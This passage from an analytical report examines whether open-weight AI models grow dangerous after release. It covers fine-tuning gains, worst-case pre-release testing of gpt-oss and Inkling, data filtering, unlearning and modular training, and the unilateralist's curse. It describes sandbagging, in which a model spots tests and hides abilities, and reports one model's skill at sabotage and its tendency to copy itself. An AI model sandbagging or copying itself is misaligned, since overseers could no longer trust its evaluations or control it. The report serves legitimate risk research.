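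The scores below come from the technical report and Cursor's product page, *Composer*. For Kimi K2.5, Cursor gives its own measurement and, where available, Moonshot's.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 as released | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% (Moonshot: 50.8%) | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (Moonshot: 73.0%) | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0% | 61.3% | not given |
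| CursorBench 3.1 (harder tasks) | not given | 52.2% | 63.2% |

These are all gains over a version the developer had released, so they bear directly on the premise, but their size depends on the test. Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench, but Cursor took those tasks from its own engineers' work and ran them with the same tools it had used in training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing faults in software, Composer 2 was 8.6 points ahead of the score Cursor measured for Kimi K2.5, but only 0.7 points ahead of the score Moonshot had reported. The gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, is harder to attribute to differences in measurement, because Composer 2.5 was 18.5 points ahead of even Moonshot's figure.

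An outside ranking supports the claim that Composer 2.5 is a strong model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In its fast mode, it cost 44 cents per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

Any company's figures for its own model warrant some caution. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, discusses a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers used extra training to improve its maths and coding. He points out that they took rival models' scores from various reports and leaderboards and did not run every model in the same way. The two figures for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual show that differences in testing can change a score by as much as the gain in question.

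#### What the gains cost

Composer 2.5 fits poorly with the idea that published weights spare weak actors the expensive part of the work. Cursor states that its own training accounts for 85% of the total compute in the model, with Moonshot's training of the original weights making up the other 15%. By that figure, Cursor used more than five times as much compute to improve the weights as Moonshot used to make them. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically cost less than a hundredth as much as the original training. Few people who download a model could do what Cursor did, and those who could would often be able to train a model of their own.

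Open-weight models can improve in narrower fields with relatively little training data. Mercor, a company that works on training AI for professional tasks, used reinforcement learning to make such models better at office work. Mercor (2026) reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled one model's score on the company's APEX-Agents benchmark. In February 2026, Mercor used about 2,000 cases to train a version of GLM-4.7, a Chinese model with 355 billion parameters. The trained version ranked first in corporate law and fourth overall.

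Mercor's account also shows how a method spreads. The company did the early work with private software. In September it reproduced the gains with a public program, extended them to a model with 397 billion parameters and published the full training script. People who had held suitable open weights since the spring could then use a method previously available only to Mercor and its partners, provided they had the chips to run it.

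Newer training methods can also help people who start with an old base model. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri describes retraining the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 on a single server. Meta's official version predates most of the recent progress in public training methods. Siri argues that turning such a model into a capable reasoning assistant now takes much less effort than many people assume.

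Following a recipe doesn't guarantee a better model, however. One developer fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B, a smaller Alibaba model, to work better with particular coding scaffolds and posted the results on Hugging Face as *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026). The training could change the model's behaviour considerably, but the effect depended heavily on the training examples, the format of the reasoning and the scaffold. Each score came from a single run, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Amateurs can improve released weights, but they can also waste a lot of time or make the model worse.

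### Do the gains level off?

Gains from a single method often level off. In the s1 experiment, researchers made the model think for longer by blocking the end of its reasoning. This stopped helping after they had done it about six times, and beyond that the model could fall into repetitive loops. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 took 394 chip-hours rather than seven, and the model solved just one more of the 30 competition problems. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 made little further progress after about five hours, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving its models at ten hours.

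Longer reasoning also helps less when the model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer reasoning was not yet an effective way to improve performance on such tasks. A model that never learned the melting point of an obscure compound can't deduce it by reasoning longer, but a scaffold with a search engine might find it in seconds. People may therefore be able to get more from released weights through other methods, even where longer reasoning doesn't help.

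Researchers disagree most about the ceiling on reinforcement learning. Some argue that it mainly teaches a model to choose reliably among solutions it could already find by luck, and that it lets the model solve few new tasks. If they are right, a tester could estimate the ceiling on release day by letting the model attempt each task many times and counting the task as solved if any attempt worked.

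When Cursor trained Composer 2, by contrast, both the model's average attempt and the best of several attempts at each task improved. Cursor concludes that the training widened the range of problems the model could solve. This is one company's result on programming tasks, with a limited number of attempts, and it came after extensive extra training on code. But it is a reason to doubt that testing a model with repeated attempts on release day would show everything that later training could bring out.

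In the model with two lines, E can keep rising even if every method levels off, as long as people find new methods often enough. Kimi K2.5 is a small example. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from at most 50.8% in Moonshot's version to 61.7% in March and 69.3% in May. Part of this rise came from spending, not new discoveries, since anyone with enough money could have begun similar training on the day Moonshot published the weights.

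None of these results shows how fast E is rising towards a level that defences can't contain. The tests measure coding, maths and office work, and a percentage score tends to flatten as it nears 100 even if the underlying ability doesn't. The results support the premise that fixed weights can become more capable within months, but not a guess at how much more capable a particular model will be in three years.

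### New models overtake improved old ones

Composer 2.5 did not stay near the top of the open-weight field for long. Moonshot's new official model, Kimi K3, overtook Cursor's improved version of the old one in about two months, before any outsider had retrained K3. In Cursor's own table, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, behind GPT-5.5 at 82.7%. In July, Moonshot reported that K3 scored 88.3% on version 2.1, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 83.4%. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but K3 beat a model that had beaten Composer 2.5 by 13 points.

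K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.5. Moonshot AI says that changes to the architecture, data and training also let K3 turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, the basis of K2.5. People can't add a new architecture to old weights the way they can add a scaffold.

A better model may also gain more from the same enhancement. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code before the reinforcement learning scored higher after it. Cursor is now moving from Kimi K2.5 to a much larger model, which it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

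This limits how much the second premise supports the argument. If a newer open model reaches a dangerous level of capability before anyone has improved the older weights to that level, releasing the older weights did not bring the point of no return forward. The premise therefore matters most for the strongest weights available at any given time, during the months before better ones replace them. Older weights may still matter to people who can't run the newest models, or who want one narrow skill and can use a good specialised version that someone has already published.

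Existing weights would matter much more if developers stopped releasing new ones. The commenter who wrote about Llama 3 405B acknowledged that its hidden potential had not mattered much, because DeepSeek had published R1, which was cheaper to run. Without R1, the commenter argued, a retrained Llama would have become the most capable open-weight reasoning model. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the best ones already released would remain the best available, and anyone who wanted a stronger open model would have to build on them. New training methods and better closed models to use as teachers would continue to appear, and people could apply both to weights that were years old.

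## Can work before release rule out later danger?

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to deal with any danger before release. It can test the model for dangerous abilities or train the model so that it doesn't acquire them. The third premise is that neither method can rule out later danger. This holds for the strongest models and for general abilities such as coding and planning, but it is less convincing for weak models and for dangers that depend on specialist knowledge, such as biological weapons.

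### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Until then, developers had usually estimated the harm from an open release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. So before OpenAI published the weights, the researchers acted as attackers and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could.

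OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who could not have built the model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which was probably better than anything this attacker would have. They first trained a version that almost never refused requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, and for cybersecurity, they used 264 practice problems from hacking competitions.

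Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The extra training made a large difference on some biology tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. But the retrained model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies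 biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on these, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Training on a stronger model's solutions and adding a simple scaffold did not help much either. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set.

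According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either subject. OpenAI also considered marginal risk, and found that on most biology tests at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

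Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the 22 (METR, 2025). OpenAI had asked METR only for improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, not for a view on whether to release the weights. METR wanted clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore learn that gpt-oss was below the High threshold but not how far below, which is what matters most if the model may improve later.

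METR also points out that the study doesn't cover a case where a biology start-up heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes its own version for others to build on. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 shows that companies do retrain open weights this heavily.

OpenAI's policy also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left it out of their study because they judged that gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. That was a reasonable use of limited time in 2025. But a system that can improve itself is closer to Yudkowsky's critical try than one that helps a novice with biology, so the study provides little evidence about the danger central to the argument.

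### The Inkling assessment

The American company Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Its own tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to use that knowledge, and misuse of the models as agents. The company also tried harmful prompts in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

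Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable people, such as those at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for behaviour that might lead to a loss of control, including scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise when it is being tested. None found an ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed.

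Thinking Machines also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. These variants gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what other open-weight models already give. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling was well below the most advanced public models on loss of control.

This assessment was broader than OpenAI's because it included scheming and sabotage, but its worst-case test was less demanding. Thinking Machines trained its model to comply, which reveals what the model can already do, while OpenAI also tried to add new ability by training gpt-oss in the dangerous subjects. Thinking Machines reports its conclusions without the scores behind them, so readers again cannot tell how close the results came to a dangerous level.

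Inkling was also an easy case because stronger open models were available. Its model card lists a score of 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 82.7% for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Within two weeks, Moonshot had published Kimi K3, which was stronger still. Anyone who wanted the strongest weights to build on would have chosen one of those two models. The assessment supports releasing Inkling, but it can't show how well the same tests would work on a model far ahead of every other open one.

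### What a test measures

Suppose testers get a score of 55 out of a model on release day, while someone with more money and patience could get 60 using methods that are already public. In the model with two lines, E on release day is 60. New methods can then raise it further, so

tested score ≤ E(0) ≤ E(t)

Better testing can close the gap between the tested score and E(0). Wallace and colleagues list several ways their tests may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and other researchers had improved results by having one agent delegate work to other agents. They also did not try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI could have addressed all of these limitations with a larger budget.

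The researchers could not have used a method that nobody had invented, whatever their budget. Similarly, those who tested Qwen2.5-32B when it was released could not have used the s1 method, which came later.

The hacking results show why a low score can mislead. The researchers found that gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. The researchers were not surprised that practice on hacking problems added little, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent. But a better scaffold or better agent training could fix these general faults, and the hacking score might then rise even if nobody had worked on hacking.

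#### How large a margin?

A developer can allow for later gains by releasing a model only if it scores well below the dangerous level. The margin has to cover what the testers missed, plus the amount by which later methods outpace the world's defences:

margin needed = (E(0) − tested score) + years × (yearly rise in E − yearly rise in D)

In the same invented example as before, D is 90 on release day and rises by 6 a year, while E rises by 12 a year, so the gap between them shrinks by 6 a year. The testers missed 5 points. To stay safe for one year, the model needs a margin of 5 + 6 = 11 points. To stay safe for five years, it needs 5 + 30 = 35 points, which is the margin of a model tested at 55 (90 − 55).

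If the developer has misjudged the pace of progress and E rises by 18 a year, the lines cross after two and a half years instead of five. By comparison, if the testers had missed nothing and E had started at 55, the crossing would have come only ten months later. In this example, a bad forecast matters much more than a test that somewhat underestimates E.

The number of years to allow for depends on how soon other developers' better models make the weights obsolete.

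Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI recommend margins of this kind, without giving a formula, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, and to repeat the relevant tests after any major change in training methods or tools. If the weights are already in circulation, a repeat test could only warn defenders.

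Their list of risks also leaves out loss of control. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. Developers mostly test for misuse, so that evidence may be slow to arrive.

A developer could base its forecast on past releases, using current methods to improve models released one or two years ago and comparing the results with their release-day scores. The gpt-oss study would be a good place to start, since it records what a serious attempt could extract in August 2025. Such comparisons would give a fair idea of the usual yearly gain. They would be much less useful for predicting the next jump like reasoning training, because a short record is a poor guide to rare, large changes.

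If a model is far below any dangerous level, that margin may be enough assurance. But a small model is not necessarily that far below. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High capability level if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Underperformance on purpose

All these estimates assume that the model performs as well as it can in tests. It might instead deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this reliably, it would have to detect tests of dangerous abilities and hold those abilities back. A developer might create this tendency by accident, for example by retraining a model whenever it scored too well at hacking.

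Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes sandbagging possible but does not show that models are doing it. A low score also does not show why a model did badly. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss did not try to use its web browser 74% of the time, and it often gave up early. The researchers attribute such failures to weak general ability, and nothing in their results suggests otherwise. But a much stronger model that was hiding its ability might behave the same way.

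Fine-tuning is a good check for hidden abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier researchers found it particularly effective at bringing them out, often with few examples. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to score highly on dangerous tasks, so its study was less vulnerable to sandbagging than one that only put questions to the released model.

This check could fail for very capable models. People may be unable to write good examples of a task that is beyond any human tester, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce good attempts at a dangerous task if the model never makes any. It is hard to imagine gpt-oss consistently holding back good attempts when it could not manage its own time limits, but a model capable enough to make a critical try might be able to.

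Sandbagging also differs from later improvement because the hidden ability is in the weights from the start. Nobody has to invent anything to bring it out, and a company that fine-tuned the model for some harmless purpose might do so by accident.

### Leaving knowledge out

If testing can't rule out a later danger, a developer might try to build a model that lacks the knowledge the danger requires. A model learns most of its facts in its main training run, from a collection of web pages, books and papers, so leaving out the dangerous documents should keep it from learning what they contain.

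O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others only on documents that passed a filter meant to remove texts related to biological threats. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and accepted it if it contained fewer than two. About 92% of the documents passed. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were really about the unwanted subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the language model and removed everything the blocklist had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

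The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one kind of test about biological threats. When the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing subject, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after the main training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the comparison models.

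These tests measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so they don't directly show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Someone could also have scored 46% on the original quiz by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone.

#### How much resistance is that?

The fine-tuning used 300 million tokens of biology text, about 1/1,800 of the amount of text on which the models first trained, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. As a share of the original training compute, Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 was roughly ten thousand times as large. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their figure is not very large in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands.

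The researchers suggest that good data may be a greater obstacle than computing power. The documents and test questions they borrowed for the experiment had cost another team more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is a serious barrier for a lone attacker today, but it will probably weaken, since a future open-weight model might write the training data.

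An attacker might not have to retrain the model. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also find and read them, so the model would add little to what a terrorist could already do. That is reassuring about misuse, but it doesn't help against a system that acts without human direction, which could do the reading itself.

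OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered the gpt-oss training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did equally well on general tests and whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but it did about as well. One explanation is that the remaining documents still contained most of the same facts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the results of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and they say developers often don't publish enough detail to compare methods.

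O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false biology by training them on misleading versions of the scientific texts. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and this training often raised the models' scores on the subject it was meant to obscure.

Even so, filtering has held up better than the alternatives. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names it one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which testers have full access to the weights, so they can retrain the model and see how it changes.

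### Making weights hard to retrain

If a model has already learned something dangerous, developers can also try to remove the knowledge through unlearning, or use tamper-resistant training to try to make the model's safeguards survive further fine-tuning. One such method, circuit breaking, alters the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects so that it can no longer use its knowledge of them.

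These methods have been fragile. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse unlearning. This is probably because the methods hide knowledge without erasing it, so a model needs only a little training to recover it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* never learned the knowledge in the first place, so they would have to be taught all of it.

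Circuit breaking did have one advantage over filtering, since it could stop a model from using a dangerous passage that someone gave it. When the researchers combined the two defences, the models withstood several kinds of attack better than they did with either alone. But none of their models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

Casper and colleagues think no safeguard can be permanent, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them. They see the realistic goal as making harmful retraining sufficiently burdensome. A useful measure would compare the cost of restoring an ability with the cost of building an equally capable model from scratch. An attacker gains almost nothing from the published weights if restoring the ability costs nearly as much, but still gains a great deal if it costs a thousandth as much. The resistance in *Deep Ignorance*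 was the best its researchers knew of, but it has been shown only against retraining at the lower of these two costs.

That standard applies to one ability at a time and depends on the attacker's methods. A safeguard that costs $10 million to undo with 2026 methods may cost much less to undo in 2028.

### Modular training

Filtering has a commercial drawback. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or someone else design a deadly pathogen. A developer that filters out virology can't sell the model to vaccine researchers, and training a separate model for them would be very expensive.

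AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a way to produce both a complete model and a version with less sensitive knowledge from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, most of the learning happens in the virology module, and the general weights change less often. When it trains on ordinary text, most of the learning happens in the general weights. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology. A company could publish the weights without the module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through a service it controls.

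They first tried this on children's stories. After they removed a topic such as aliens from a small model, it performed almost exactly as if it had never been trained on stories about aliens. They next trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the module for a subject worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the deleted knowledge was similarly hard to restore by fine-tuning. When they used an unlearning method for comparison, fine-tuning restored almost all of the model's earlier ability.

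Modular training may also cope better than filtering with imperfect labels, which is important because nobody can sort trillions of tokens without mistakes. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, the modules still separated the subjects much better than filtering did.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting the virology module set larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size. But a large model could still be better at virology than a small one. For example, without its virology module, a small model might perform like an ordinary small model halfway through training, and a large one like an ordinary large model a fifth of the way through. The large model has lost more of the ability it would have had, but it may still have more than the small one. Roland and colleagues confirm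 that the bigger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is the level a defence has to hold against.

Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models, and the researchers still need to work out how to train a modular model to follow instructions.

### Which dangers can training remove?

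The case for removing dangerous abilities is strongest in biology. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that a model learns these from specific documents. If those documents are filtered out, general reasoning may not be enough to reconstruct the findings. But the company treats this as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that a capable model might work out what was removed and that dangerous science may be too hard to separate from ordinary science.

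Filtering has worked less well on general tendencies. Removing toxic text from training data has not consistently made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a tendency doesn't require precise knowledge. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words, but it can't give the correct temperature for a chemical reaction unless it has seen the figure or can work it out.

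Hacking falls somewhere in between. A developer can leave out texts on breaking into computers, and Roland and colleagues confined cybersecurity to a module. But they measured how well the model predicted text about the subject, not whether it could carry out an attack. The gpt-oss study suggests that general skill as an agent may matter more than knowledge of security, since the model's worst failures had little to do with that knowledge. Defenders also need many of the same skills as attackers, because finding a flaw is much of the work of an attack, and a programmer has to find the flaw before repairing it.

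Coding, planning and AI research skills would be even harder to remove, because developers build their models to be good at them. Autonomous replication depends on skills such as renting servers, installing software and moving large files, which are normal tasks for a business agent. Removing the documents that teach these skills would ruin the product and might not remove the abilities. Casper and colleagues warn that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, so an unsafe ability might emerge from documents that a filter correctly judged harmless.

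Withholding knowledge from a model would therefore affect the systems that Yudkowsky gave as examples of a critical try very differently. To build molecular machines, a system would need a great deal of specialist science, some of which a developer might be able to withhold. To break into computers and build something smarter than itself, it would need programming and machine learning, which are among the main things customers want from these models. To manipulate people, it would need to understand them, and almost any novel or internet forum could teach it something about that. A system that could get onto the internet could also look up much of the science its developer had left out.

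## Does the least cautious developer set the date?

Caution by most developers achieves little if even one other developer publishes dangerous weights. The fourth premise is that one will. This is likely when many developers decide separately, because each additional developer raises the chance that at least one publishes. But only a handful of companies publish the strongest open weights. Most are Chinese, and in late 2026 several began to limit what they release.

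### The unilateralist's curse

Ten neighbours share a garden with an old oak, and each has the right to cut it down. Nine think the tree is sound, but the tenth believes it is about to fall on the house and cuts it down. All ten wanted what was best for everyone, but the most worried neighbour made an irreversible decision for the rest.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a general problem. If any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, and each acts on their own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should. Everyone's judgement contains some error, and whoever acts tends to be the person who rates the step most highly. That person has probably overrated it. The more people who can act, the larger the biggest error is likely to be.

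Suppose ten developers each have a similar model that would be dangerous if published, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one of them releases the model is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With twenty developers, the chance that at least one errs would be 64%. To bring that chance down to 5% for ten developers, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

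Real developers are not equally careful, and one careless company can account for most of the risk. Suppose nine of the ten have a 1% chance of a wrong release and the tenth has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one of them makes a wrong release is then about 36%. Making the nine careful developers perfect would lower it only to 30%, while making the tenth as careful as the others would lower it to below 10%.

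### Shared evidence and shared rules

The 40% figure holds only if the developers make mistakes independently. It changes a great deal if they share evidence or need each other's agreement, even though each developer is still wrong about 5% of the time.

| How the ten developers decide | Chance that someone releases the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Each relies on its own judgement | 40% |
| A shared test misleads all of them 3% of the time, and each also has a 2% chance of its own error | 21% |
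| All rely entirely on one shared test | 5% |
| Each judges separately, but nobody releases unless at least two think it safe | 9% |

A shared test helps because, for the critical try, ten developers who make the same mistake do no more damage than one who makes it alone. But the total risk can't fall below the test's own error rate. If there is a 20% chance that all ten fail to foresee the same later improvement, for example, the total risk is at least 20%, however well they cooperate. The curse explains why separate misjudgements add up, but not the errors that everyone makes at once, which may be the larger problem for open weights.

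A second opinion is useful mainly when the other developer has different evidence. For example, a developer that has spent a month retraining its own model to hack may have found a danger that a developer using only standard tests has missed.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, disputes the common view that the unilateralist's curse is a flaw in collective action that inherently affects all agents. A developer that knows about the curse can allow for it without consulting anyone. If nine similar companies have kept similar models private, their restraint is evidence that a tenth considering release has overlooked something.

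Developers can allow for the unilateralist's curse by setting a higher bar for release. Suppose ten developers independently score a model's release by its benefits minus its harms, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 10 points, and the true score is −16.5. Each has about a 5% chance of wrongly scoring it above zero, so if they release whenever their score is positive, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If each released only when its score was above 9, that chance would fall to about 5%. The higher bar would seldom block a good model. If the true score were +10, each developer would have a slightly better than even chance of clearing the bar, so at least one of the ten almost certainly would.

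This correction works only for developers that want to make it, and a company that expects to profit from a release has a reason not to. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. But a group could take this too far. If all ten neighbours had to agree before anyone could cut down the oak, the least worried neighbour could keep a rotten tree standing until it fell.

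The title of another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, states the opposite view. The post says that people tend to cite the curse to stop others from doing something that might cause harm. The case for acting alone is good when others can undo a mistake, since the group keeps the good ideas and drops the bad ones. It is much weaker for publishing weights, because nobody can take them back.

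### Marginal risk

Most developers that explain a release compare their model with what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that critics should show the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk these models add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search.

Criminals wrote fraudulent emails, for example, long before language models existed, and spam filters and banks' security checks stop many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. The marginal risk of an open model in this case is only the extra fraud that gets past those defences because of the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some studies had shown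 that a model could supply dangerous information but had not checked whether a search engine could do the same.

For a single release, it is sensible to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what is already available. If every library has a book on picking locks, a shop that refuses to sell it protects nobody and deprives honest buyers. The second *International AI Safety Report* also discusses open releases in terms of marginal risk, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied partly on comparisons with other open models for gpt-oss and Inkling, respectively.

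The difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, and each correctly finds that its own model raises the risk by only 3% compared with what was there before. The total rise is

1.03¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 34%

After twenty-four such releases, the risk would have doubled without anyone deciding that it should. The Centre for Future Generations made a similar complaint about gpt-oss, calling OpenAI's comparison with existing models "a moving target".

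One remedy is for developers to compare every new model with what was available on one fixed date, and agree to keep the total rise to 10% or less. If each model added 3%, they could release three but not a fourth. The fourth developer would probably feel unfairly treated, since its model adds no more than the others did, so every developer would need to accept the limit beforehand.

A percentage is a suitable measure for crime, which tends to increase gradually as more people get better tools, but a critical try depends on reaching a certain level. In the model with two lines, suppose the world's defences can contain anything below 90, the best open weights can reach 80, and each new release adds one point. The tenth release reaches 90 but adds no more than the first did, so a developer that looked only at the size of its own step would see no special reason to stop.

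Judging releases by their marginal risk also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose one of ten developers wrongly publishes a dangerous model. The other nine can then truthfully say that their own models add almost no risk, and publish them too. If the first model is hard to run or retrain, the later ones may make its dangerous capabilities much easier to use, even if each scored no higher than the first when it was released.

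### What developers do before they publish

Developers differ widely in how much they test before a release and how much they tell others about it. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, including the worst-case retraining. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check this.

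Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. Outside researchers later carried out their own, which they called preliminary. They found that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It did not seem able to find and exploit software flaws on its own at the level of the best models. The researchers were more worried by its skill at sabotage and its tendency to copy itself, though they saw no sign of long-term malicious goals. Cursor then retrained these weights for Composer 2 and 2.5, so other companies were already building on the model without any safety results from Moonshot.

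Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 service on July 16 and released the weights on July 27. In between, the British AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking abilities, and they published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days is too short for the kind of retraining that might reveal hidden abilities, but a developer can still cancel a release in that time.

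Companies have also made general promises. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk. The framework that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, wrote with Concordia AI recommends a safety margin.

#### DeepSeek's three tiers

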